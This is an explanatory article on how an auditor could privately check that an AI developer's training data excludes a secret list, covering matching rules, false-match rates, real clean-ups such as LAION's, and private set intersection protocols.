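# Private checks that an AI training set excludes a secret list

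## What a private exclusion check is supposed to establish

A private exclusion check tests whether AI training data contains anything from a secret list. A developer holds the corpus, the full collection of data on which it trains a model, and does not want outsiders to see it. An auditor, perhaps a government institute or an independent evaluator, holds a list of items that the corpus must not contain, and the list is too sensitive to show to the developer. The two want a one-bit answer, yes or no, to whether the corpus and the list share any item, without learning anything else about each other's data.

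The techniques come from cryptography and secure hardware, and many are older than today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Their use on training data is recent and mostly limited to proposals and small trials.

### Searching a corpus without seeing it

One of those trials took place in 2024. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that works on language models, acted as the developer and hosted a non-public training set of more than 200,000 documents. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, supplied PySyft, a library that lets outsiders run calculations on data they cannot read. An outside evaluator wanted to know whether the training set contained material on three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The partners chose these fairly benign agents as stand-ins for dangerous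 ones. Most of the documents were ordinary web text, but the UK AI Safety Institute had contributed a private dataset with a lot of information about the three agents.

The set-up had two servers, according to the notes to OpenMined's published code, *llm-training-data-eval* (2024). One was open to the evaluator and held only mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The other was inside the developer's own network and held the real corpus. The evaluator studied the mock data, used it to write and test a search program, and submitted the program to the developer, who read it and could approve it or ask for changes. After approval, the program ran on the real corpus, and the developer inspected the output before releasing any of it. In this case the evaluator received a summary and none of the documents.

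The search used a keyword method, which ranks a document by how often it uses the search term and gives less weight to terms that are common across documents. It flagged roughly 60 documents. The method worked tolerably for "subtilis". Of the documents it returned, 79% were relevant (precision), and it found 79% of the relevant ones (recall). Precision and recall fell to 21% and 57% for "influenza", and to 11% and 60% for "RSV". EleutherAI reasonably played down these figures, because the trial was about the method of access and its goal was a yes-or-no answer on whether the agents were present.

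Search errors can make a binary answer wrong. A search that misses four in ten relevant documents will still give the right answer when the corpus holds dozens of them, but if the corpus holds only one, the search may well miss it and report a clean result. When nine in ten flagged documents are irrelevant, the check will usually report "something in common" for a clean corpus, and anyone who sees only that answer can't review the flagged documents to correct the mistake. EleutherAI's staff could review them because they owned the data.

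The trial protected the corpus but not the query, since the developer read every line of the evaluator's program, including the search terms. This is harmless when the term is "influenza", but an evaluator searching for distinctive passages of a dangerous laboratory protocol would have revealed them to the developer during the review. The review also gives the developer a veto. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that in OpenMined's deployments up to then, owners could approve or deny every research question.

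### Two secrets at once

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formalizes this difficulty. A model owner M and an evaluator E each have a set of information they want to keep from the other, Pₘ and Pₑ respectively, and a set of information they need from the other for the evaluation, Rₘ and Rₑ. A privacy problem exists if one party needs something the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if this holds in both directions, that is, if Pₘ ∩ Rₑ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ are both non-empty.

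An exclusion check fits the definition closely. The corpus belongs to Pₘ because developers spend heavily to assemble their data and some of it comes from users of their other services. Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy can also shield a developer from copyright claims. The auditor needs to know something about the corpus, so Rₑ overlaps with Pₘ. The list belongs to Pₑ. The developer has no direct need for the list, but it does need assurance that the auditor's program does only what the two agreed on. The usual way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor at work, which exposes the list. The definition counts assurances as information, so what the developer requires overlaps with Pₑ.

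Bucknall and colleagues found that existing proposals, such as OpenMined's code review, mainly protected the owner. They also mention a low-tech alternative, a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, but they doubt that developers would easily give up that much control.

The intermediary is still a useful fiction, because it shows what a perfect check would do. Suppose both sides trusted a referee completely. The developer gives the referee the corpus C and the auditor gives the referee the list L. The referee applies the matching rule, the agreed definition of when a piece of the corpus counts as an item on the list, and announces the value of one function:

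f(C, L) = 1 if C ∩ L = ∅, and f(C, L) = 0 otherwise.

Here C ∩ L is the set of items that the two sets share under the matching rule, and ∅ is the empty set, so 1 means they have nothing in common and 0 means they have something in common. Both sides learn that bit and any sizes they agreed to reveal, such as the number of items in each set. The auditor does not learn what else the corpus contains, and the developer does not learn what is on the list or which document caused a 0. A real check is good to the extent that it gives the same result without the referee.

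The best-known cryptographic relative of this function is private set intersection (PSI), a family of protocols for comparing sets. In the form that *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes, the parties learn the intersection and nothing more. An exclusion check should reveal less, because a developer who saw the intersection would know exactly which of its documents the auditor considers dangerous. *DP-PSI* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes protocols that reveal the intersection from protocols that hide it from both parties and compute only some function of the matches. The ideal check is of the second kind, and its function has about the smallest output possible.

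### What a clean answer claims

People who hear that a training set passed such a check may take away any of three statements:

- The data the developer submitted has nothing in common with the list.
- The developer trained the model on that data and on nothing else.
- The model lacks the ability that the list was meant to keep out of it.

Only the statement about the submitted data follows from f(C, L) = 1. The other two need separate evidence, but it is easy to move from one statement to the next without it. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, its account of the 2024 trial, describes the aim as finding out whether the model "was trained and thus had access to dangerous knowledge" on the agents. The trial, however, searched a set of documents and did not test a model.

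The partners recognized that their check did not link the submitted data to the model. EleutherAI listed as future work a way to give evaluators confidence that the search had run as specified and on the promised data. Without one, a developer could run the correct protocol on different data, which is called input substitution. Researchers have begun to work on linking a dataset to a finished model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a chain of cryptographic records that the trainer can add to but not rewrite, and that a verifier can use to check whether a given sample went into a training run. Its guarantees apply when the verifier has both the model and the training data, or the finished model alone. They do not apply when outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's interface, which is the access an auditor of a closed developer normally has.

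A model can have abilities that its developer tried to prevent by filtering the training data. Scale, an AI data company, reports on joint research into biological models, which learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers of these models remove data on dangerous pathogens before training, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers and that common techniques can recover it. So even if the submitted data excludes the list and the developer trained only on that data, the model may still have the abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent.

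How much this matters depends on what is on the list. Four kinds come up, and they are secret for different reasons.

A list of hazardous biological data, such as the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, is kept secret because it could help someone do harm. The main concern is whether the model could help someone do harm, and a training set that excludes the list is only indirect evidence about that.

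**Held-out test questions** are questions that an evaluator has never published, so that no model can have learned the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who peeked at the exam. A private exclusion check mainly needs to establish whether the model trained on the questions, so showing that some other dataset excludes them would be useless.

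**Known child-abuse images** are a different case because their presence in a corpus is wrong in itself, whatever a model later learns from them. Showing that the data excludes them is therefore close to showing what matters, provided the check covers all the data the developer holds. The list must be secret because even the images' locations can lead people to them. For example, the image dataset LAION-5B consists of web addresses and descriptions, so anyone who compared the versions before and after a clean-up could find the removed addresses.

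**Protected records** include medical files and other personal data. The list itself may reveal who was a patient. Whoever asks for the check usually wants to know whether the developer has used the records as well as whether it holds them.

For all four, the check can test only for items already on the list. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about any yes-or-no lookup in a dataset, which they think is useful for spotting copyright violations but probably inadequate for an open-ended search for harmful content.

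### What disclosure law requires instead

No law appears to require anything like this check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data transparency into levels. Level 1 is documentation that describes the data and how the developer obtained it. Level 2 is access to the data itself, in three grades. Membership access (2a) lets someone submit a document and learn whether the dataset includes it. Subset access (2b) opens part of the data, and full access (2c) opens all of it.

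A private exclusion check is a form of membership access that combines all the items on a list into one question and hides that question from the party answering it. Shen and colleagues found that membership access is the minimum needed for people to learn whether a developer used their personal information, for assurance about copyright, or for finding test questions in training data, and that no current policy mandates it. Hiding the question does not remove another difficulty they identified, which is that someone needs access to the actual training data to verify the yes-or-no answer.

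The law's requirements are at level 1. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide. These include the sources of the data and whether any of it is personal or under copyright. An illustrator might learn from such a summary which sources a developer used and when it collected from them, but *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues rate Anthropic's summary as the most detailed of those they compared, and describe OpenAI's and Google's as brief and vague.

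The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, but it has them use a common template, and the European Commission can fine violators from August 2026. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency. Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced through California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of at most $2,500 per violation.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish even a summary of their training data. It called its training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge declined to halt the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Another California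 bill, AB 412, would go further by making developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. It was still before the legislature in June 2026, when Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argued that this information often does not exist. A yes-or-no answer from a private check would reveal far less than a list of works, which is a large part of its appeal to a developer as protective of its data as xAI.

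### The building blocks

The proposals for a private check draw on a small stock of tools.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct an arbitrary document from its hash. Changing one character gives a quite different hash, so comparing hashes finds only exact copies.

A **commitment** is a short value that a party publishes to bind itself to some data without revealing the data. If the party later swaps the data, the new data will not match the published value, which exposes the swap.

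A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of proof with a commitment. A trainer first commits to a model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The auditor chooses test sequences only after that, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model scores on those sequences without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations that the method covers took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. The method works without access to the training data, so it cannot show what the data left out. That would require a **non-membership proof**, which shows that a given item is absent from a committed set.

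**Secure multiparty computation** (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the textbook case, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They exchange scrambled messages according to a fixed procedure, and at the end each learns only the answer. PSI applies the same idea to sets.

A **trusted execution environment** (TEE), or enclave, uses hardware to achieve a similar result. An Anthropic paper on confidential computing describes it as an isolated area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor can also issue an **attestation**, a signed statement of which program is running inside. Two parties can each check the attestation, send in their secrets and receive only the agreed output. Unlike with MPC, they have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

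Cryptographers also specify whom a protocol protects against. **Semi-honest** parties follow every step correctly but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. **Malicious** parties may also depart from the steps, for example by sending malformed messages to extract more information or force a false result. Protection against malicious parties usually requires more computation, but it matters in an audit because a developer with something to hide has a motive to depart from the protocol.

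### What developers have tried so far

A search of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no published case of anyone running a complete private exclusion check on a large developer's training corpus. The 2024 trial with EleutherAI used real documents, but far fewer than a commercial corpus contains, and it did not keep the query secret.

The closest example involving a large developer hides a model rather than a training corpus. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing the model's weights, while Google could not see their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The evaluation ran the model on the questions inside an enclave on Google's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 processor. One set of questions came from the reserve of a safety benchmark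 called AILuminate, which no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another. A 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used the same general design, but the model (the old GPT-2) and the biology questions were both public, so no secrets were at risk.

The Gemini pilot was new in using real secrets on both sides. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose both gaps, and say that legal agreements and code review now hold such work back more than computing costs do. The pilot keeps test questions from leaking into a developer's future training data. An exclusion check must establish whether a list of questions is already in the data the developer has used, which the pilot could not do because no training corpus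 entered the enclave.

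## Choosing the list and deciding what counts as a match

A trusted referee could use judgment in applying the matching rule, but a protocol can only test whether two strings of bits are equal. The parties must therefore settle in advance how to turn a document into strings and how many equal strings make a match. Suppose the list holds a laboratory procedure and the corpus holds the same procedure with British spelling. One rule will give "nothing in common" and another "something in common", and each answer will be correct under the rule that produced it.

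Shen and colleagues call membership of a training set an "inherently fuzzy concept". In their example, an inspector searches a developer's data for a passage word for word, when the real aim is to find any use of it, including misspelled, paraphrased or translated versions. Developers already face this problem in two routine tasks, removing duplicates from their data and removing test questions so that a model's scores are meaningful. Most published matching rules for text come from these tasks.

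### Exact copies

The simplest rule is to compare hashes of whole documents. Developers usually normalise the text first, removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters or extra spaces. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, computes a 256-bit hash of the normalised text. For some kinds of record, it hashes the instruction and the answer; for others, it also includes answers that human or automatic raters rejected. Two parties who hashed different parts of the same record would get different hashes and miss the match.

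This rule almost never gives a false match, but it misses a copy with one corrected typo, a copy with a website's menu attached, and half a copy. Shen and colleagues see this "dependence on exactness" as a key drawback of cryptographic approaches, because a slightly reworded text can mean the same thing. They suggest it may limit such methods mostly to data that can be written in only one way, such as metadata and timestamps.

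The test for equality has to be exact, but it can probably still detect edited copies of a document. The parties can apply it to many small pieces of the document and count how many match, so an edit prevents only the pieces it changes from matching.

### Shared word sequences

The usual pieces are **n-grams**, runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open models, describes searching all their training data for 8-token sequences from benchmarks, the standard tests for models. When the program found one, it extended the match token by token and scored the overlap. Rare sequences counted for more than common ones, and short test items had to match more closely than long ones. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. By the time of the report, this had caught 197,149 matches in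 88,625 documents, most of them near-exact copies. According to the report, the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

Other developers draw the line elsewhere. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers remove a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences of any test item. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for very large text collections, cuts each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and calculates

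η = (number of the item's strings that occur in the corpus) / (number of strings in the item).

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and "dirty" if it is 80% or higher. A one-bit answer can't represent all three categories, so the parties to an exclusion check would have to decide whether suspicious items count as matches. They would also have to decide whether the matching strings must all come from one document, as the Beam rule requires. Without that requirement, an item made of stock phrases can score high under the η rule even if no document contains it.

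If a match is defined as a shared sequence of tokens, a short minimum length flags text that overlaps by chance, and a long one misses copies with small edits. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether any length avoids both problems in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce when given the first. They then removed matches to those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they removed only exact 50-token matches, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they removed everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could complete about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

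For every leftover passage they looked up, Liu and colleagues found near-copies that had slipped past the filter. They concluded that no single n defines membership satisfactorily. They also showed that someone can deliberately build a dataset that passes an n-gram test and still teaches a model the text. An n-gram rule is therefore much better evidence about a careless developer than about a dishonest one.

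Rewording is a larger gap. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. These are training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. The search relied on language models to compare meanings, which is hard to do inside a cryptographic protocol. It found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The researchers then applied the published rules of several developers to the duplicates they had found:

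| Rule | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested rules together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures overstate the problem for most exclusion checks, because 63% of the CodeForces duplicates were different problems with the same underlying solution, which few people would call copies. But another 15% were nearly word-for-word restatements, and that 15% alone is more than all the rules together removed.

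How similar two texts must be to count as a match depends on the list. A reworded version of a held-out test question in the corpus can spoil the test just as a copy can. But if the list contains protected medical records, a record of a different patient with the same illness should not count as a match.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that one of the Olmo 3 datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers reported scores. The developers have since corrected the error.

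### Near-duplicates

**MinHash** estimates how similar two documents are from short fingerprints. It treats each document as the set of its short sequences and estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all their sequences that both contain. A program applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two documents have the same smallest value is equal to J. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, and the share of values that agree is an estimate of J. Every step is again a test for equality, so the method fits cryptographic protocols fairly well.

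MinHash tolerates scattered edits that would change a hash of the whole document, but its results depend heavily on the settings. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), a study of duplicates in collections of program code, compares two configurations. Deduplication for The Stack, a large code collection, used single tokens and a similarity threshold of 0.85. The developers of a later model, SantaCoder, switched to 5-token sequences and a threshold of 0.7, which removed a further 16–20% of files. In an exclusion check, a similar change in settings could move that many files from "absent" to "present" with no change to the data.

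Whether two documents match also depends partly on chance. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so programs divide each fingerprint into bands and compare two documents only if at least one band is identical in both. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, used 8 bands of 8 values. Two documents with similarity s then have a probability of 1 − (1 − s⁸)⁸ of being compared. That is 99% for s = 0.9 but only 77% for s = 0.8, the corpus's threshold for a duplicate. A borderline copy can count as a match with one set of random hash functions and not with another, so the parties would have to specify the hash functions as part of the rule.

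The Polish corpus also shows that MinHash misses some matches. A clean transcription of a book and a machine-read scan of an older edition, with period spelling, share too few sequences for MinHash to match them. MinHash also misses short passages inside long documents. If a 200-word passage appears in a 20,000-word document, the similarity of the two is about 1%, far below any usual threshold. After removing duplicates with MinHash, the corpus's developers tested 2,944 sampled documents for containment and found that about 6% were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. A secret list of passages would need a containment test of this kind, since a document can include a passage without being similar to it overall.

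*Datasig*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, applies MinHash to whole datasets. It computes an exact hash of each image or text, then reduces the set of hashes to a fingerprint of 400 values. It estimates the similarity of two datasets from their fingerprints, with an error of about 5 percentage points. The company tested it by comparing the full training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with half of that set. The estimated similarity was 52.5%, and the true figure was 50%.

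Datasig can help show that two models used much the same data, which is what the company made it for, but it can't support an exclusion check. Its first step is an exact hash, so an altered copy counts as a different data point. The more serious obstacle is the difference in size between the corpus and the list. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion items contains an entire list of 100,000. Their similarity is then 1 in 100,000. The probability that even one of the 400 values agrees is about 0.4%, so the fingerprints would almost certainly show no overlap.

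### Images

An exact hash of an image file changes when someone saves the picture at a different size or quality. A **perceptual hash** is calculated from how the picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes, and two pictures match if their hashes differ by less than a set threshold. This method catches resized and recompressed copies, but it can miss heavily altered ones and cannot recognise a new picture of the same kind. Choosing the threshold is again a problem, because a generous one will match different pictures that happen to look alike.

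### One false match is enough

When developers clean their own data, a false match removes one harmless document. The Beam developers say they accept some false positives when removing duplicates. But in an exclusion check with a yes-or-no answer, a single false match makes the answer wrong.

Suppose each comparison of two unrelated pieces has a probability p of giving a false match, and the check makes n independent comparisons. The probability of at least one false match is

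1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a billion and n is a billion, a clean corpus has about a 63% chance of failing the check. To reduce that chance to 1%, p would have to be about one in 100 billion. In practice, comparisons are not independent, because the same licence text or page footer recurs across many documents. If one such phrase gets onto the list, a false match is practically certain.

Some false matches come from the hashes themselves. Two different pieces can have the same hash by accident, which is called a collision, and the length of the hash determines how often this happens. With N pieces in the corpus, M items on the list and hashes of b bits, the expected number of collisions is N × M / 2ᵇ. For 10 billion pieces and 100,000 items:

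- with 64-bit hashes it is about 0.00005;
- with 48-bit hashes it is between 3 and 4, so a false alarm is all but certain.

Shorter hashes save time and memory, but removing 16 bits here makes the check worthless. Cutting the text into smaller pieces also makes chance collisions more likely. Several of the K2-Horizon models were trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which contains roughly that many overlapping 8-token sequences. If each of 100,000 list items has 100 such sequences of its own, even 64-bit hashes give about 12 expected collisions. The parties can avoid this by using 128-bit hashes or by requiring many sequences from one item to match.

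Longer hashes don't prevent false matches caused by the matching rule. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million machine-written science documents, which its developers searched for test questions with an n-gram tool. The tool reported 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but the developers inspected them by hand and found that all were false. That is about one false match for every 840,000 documents, an excellent rate for cleaning data, but a one-bit check against SQuAD would have reported "something in common". The K2-Horizon team also reviewed the results for each benchmark and dataset before deciding what to remove, a step that a private check lacks.

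A stricter matching rule prevents false alarms but misses more altered copies. Exact or nearly exact matching is therefore the only kind of rule for which a single yes-or-no answer over billions of documents is likely to be reliable, but finding no match then rules out only exact or nearly exact copies.

### Lists of known items

Exact matching suits a list of specific items that someone has already identified. The best-documented precedent is the clean-up of LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to public images that many developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child-abuse images. Its researchers used exact and perceptual hashes, along with analysis of the images themselves, to find 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media, a technology news site.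 LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it.

LAION (2024) reports that it cleaned up its dataset using hash lists from two child-protection bodies: 2.2 million hashes from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and 14 million from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). The Stanford study's author supplied another 3,114. LAION had already computed hashes of the images in its dataset in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could check for matches without anyone opening a link or looking at a picture. It found 1,129 matches with the C3P list, 18 with the IWF list and 1,714 with the Stanford hashes. After allowing for overlap, it removed 2,236 links. It reissued the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions.

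At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links found matched only the Stanford hashes, so the 16.2 million hashes from the child-protection bodies did not match nearly half of the links found. A likely reason is that LAION matched exact hashes, while the Stanford researchers had also used perceptual hashes, which can match altered copies.

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the dataset probably contained thousands more such images, because Stanford had checked only a subset of the files. LAION replied that its own search had refuted such extrapolations and that 2,236 was an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. That limit holds only for exact copies of images that the organisations knew of by July 2024, and not for altered copies or images that nobody had yet reported.

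The clean-up was not a private check, because LAION received the hash lists and its dataset was public. The removed links that were on the lists still had to stay secret. LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so comparing the old and new versions does not reveal which ones were on the lists.

Amazon has screened training data in a similar way on a larger scale. During 2025 it reported hundreds of thousands of suspected child-abuse items in data it had gathered for AI, and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, puts the number of reports in the first half of the year at 380,000, all of them hash matches with known material. An Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that "yields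 a high percentage of false positives", as quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Exact hashes have no threshold, so Amazon was presumably using perceptual ones. An over-inclusive threshold makes sense when a false match leads only to an unnecessary report and a deleted picture. At the same threshold, a one-bit check would very likely fail even a clean corpus.

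### Lists that stand for a topic

An auditor may care less about particular items than about a subject, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. The list is then only a sample of the material on that subject, and a training set can exclude every item on it but still contain many similar ones.

LAION's clean-up shows how much broader a precautionary filter can be than a check against a list. To catch images that were not on any list, LAION also used an automatic classifier and a keyword filter, with the classifier's threshold set just low enough to cover the known cases. This removed 65 million samples, about 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. That is reasonable as a precaution for a public dataset, but an exclusion check with the same matching rule would report "something in common" for practically any collection of web images.

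For biology, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a way to decide which data belongs on a list. Their **Biosecurity Data Level** (BDL) framework sorts data by the abilities it may give an AI model:

| Level | What a model might learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
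| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms |

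Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that some developers have to "make their best guess" about which viral data to exclude because they lack expert guidance.

The levels can't yet serve as a matching rule, because data belongs to a level if experts would reasonably expect it to teach a model certain things, and no program can test for that by comparing strings. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses and want scientists and policymakers to translate them into objective classifications. They also point out a weakness in their main assumption, that data gives a model abilities close to what the data describes. Experiments that left viral data out of training offer some support for this assumption, but several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are mainly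 meant to control. If models can generalise that far, the framework will need revision.

The framework mainly covers new data whose creators have not yet made it widely available. This makes an exclusion check more practical, because whoever controls a BDL-4 dataset has the exact records and can list them. The check then looks for known items rather than a topic, so strict matching can work. However, a clean answer would mean only that the corpus does not contain those records in a form the rule recognises. The corpus could still contain a journal article that reports the same findings in other words.

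## Comparing the two sets by cryptographic protocol

Once the parties have agreed on a matching rule, each can turn its data into a set of short strings, and the check is whether any string is in both sets. Exchanging hashes and looking for equal ones would find the matches, but a hash protects only text that nobody can guess. A developer with the auditor's hashes could hash every document it owns, and any other text it could think of, to see which ones were on the list. Private set intersection (PSI) prevents this by adding a secret key to the hashing, so that neither party can test a guess without the other's help.

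### The Diffie-Hellman version

One of the oldest forms of PSI uses the Diffie-Hellman technique, which works because the order of two exponents doesn't matter: (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ. In a toy example, the items are small numbers and all arithmetic is modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The developer's items are 2 and 3, and its secret exponent is 3. The auditor's items are 3 and 13, and its secret exponent is 5.

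1. The developer masks its items by cubing them. 2³ is 8, and 3³ is 27, which leaves 4. It sends 8 and 4 to the auditor.
2. The auditor masks its items by raising them to the fifth power. 3⁵ is 243, which leaves 13, and 13⁵ leaves 4. It sends 13 and 4 to the developer.
3. Each party applies its own exponent to the numbers it received. The auditor turns 8 and 4 into 16 and 12, and the developer turns 13 and 4 into 12 and 18.
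4. They exchange these results and look for a number in both sets.

| | Developer's items | Auditor's items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | 3, 13 |
| After the owner's exponent | 8, 4 | 13, 4 |
| After both exponents | 16, 12 | 12, 18 |

The shared 12 shows the match, because each party's 3 has now been raised to the same two exponents. Masked values can be compared only after both exponents have been applied. The 4 in both first messages is a coincidence, because it stands for 3 in one and 13 in the other.

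With numbers this small, the masks are easy to undo. The auditor sent 13 and got back 12, so it can try powers of 13 until one leaves 12. The square leaves 8 and the cube leaves 12, so the developer's exponent is 3, and the auditor can reverse it on 8 and 4 to recover 2 and 3. Finding the exponent from the numbers sent and returned is the **discrete logarithm** problem. Real systems therefore use very large groups (a group is the set of values on which the arithmetic operates), often points on an elliptic curve. A common choice has about 2²⁵² elements, far too many for trial and error.

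Real systems also hash each item into the group before masking it, partly because documents are not numbers and partly because masking preserves multiplication. The auditor can multiply 8 and 4, the developer's masked values for 2 and 3, to get 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. Masking 6 also gives 9, so the auditor has produced a masked 6 without asking the developer for it. Hashing prevents this because the hash of 6 is unrelated to the hashes of 2 and 3.

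### What the variants disclose

This basic protocol reveals well over one bit of information. Each party can count the other's items. If the auditor returns 16 and 12 in the same order as it received 8 and 4, the developer also learns that its item 3 was the match. The auditor likewise learns which of its items the corpus contains.

Most published protocols are designed to reveal the intersection of the two sets, and the fastest reported times are for that task. *Earn While You Reveal* (Abadi, 2023) points out that a non-empty result always discloses something about the parties' sets. If the corpus contains nothing on the list, the intersection is empty, and revealing it discloses no more than a yes-or-no answer would. The two kinds of protocol differ in what they reveal only when there is a match, but the parties have to choose one before they know whether there is.

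Other protocols reveal only the size of the intersection. In the toy example, the auditor could shuffle 16 and 12 before returning them, and the developer would then see that one item matched but not which. Domingo-Ferrer, Wu and Blanco-Justicia (2015), in *Flexible and Robust Privacy-Preserving Implicit Authentication*, reach the same result with a polynomial. One party builds a polynomial that equals zero exactly at its own items. For 2 and 3 this is

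p(x) = (x − 2)(x − 3) = x² − 5x + 6.

One party has the items 2 and 3, so it forms the polynomial x² − 5x + 6, which equals 0 only at those items. It encrypts the coefficients (1, −5 and 6) with a scheme that allows calculation on encrypted numbers. The other party evaluates the encrypted polynomial at each of its own items, multiplies each result by a random number and shuffles the results. Its item 3 gives 0, which stays 0 after the multiplication, while 13 gives 110, which becomes a random number. When the first party decrypts the results, it can only count the zeros. Both parties still learn how many items the other has. The method is also slow for large sets, because every evaluation uses every coefficient. With 100,000 items on one side and 10 billion on the other, it takes 10¹⁵ operations on encrypted numbers.

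xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau, has tried out a protocol of this family, Google's open-source Private Join and Compute. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (xD, 2025) describes the trial. xD wanted to test whether a model is equally accurate for different demographic groups when the model's owner does not hold the demographic data. One party enters a list of people in a demographic group. The model's owner enters the people on whom it tested the model, with a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one. Both parties learn N, the number of people in both datasets, and the model's owner also learns K, the sum of those people's 1s and 0s. The model's accuracy for the group is K / N. Neither party learns which people are in both datasets.

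xD ran the demonstration on public data and called it a first step towards a service that other agencies could use. For an exclusion check, N alone would be enough, since N = 0 means "nothing in common". A positive N would disclose more than the parties need, for example whether the developer overlooked one document or has the auditor's entire list. A small pilot with real records also exists. Researchers led by Georgetown University used PSI to link US Department of Education data with student-loan records without revealing social security numbers, according to the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Input privacy for vertical federated learning* (2024).

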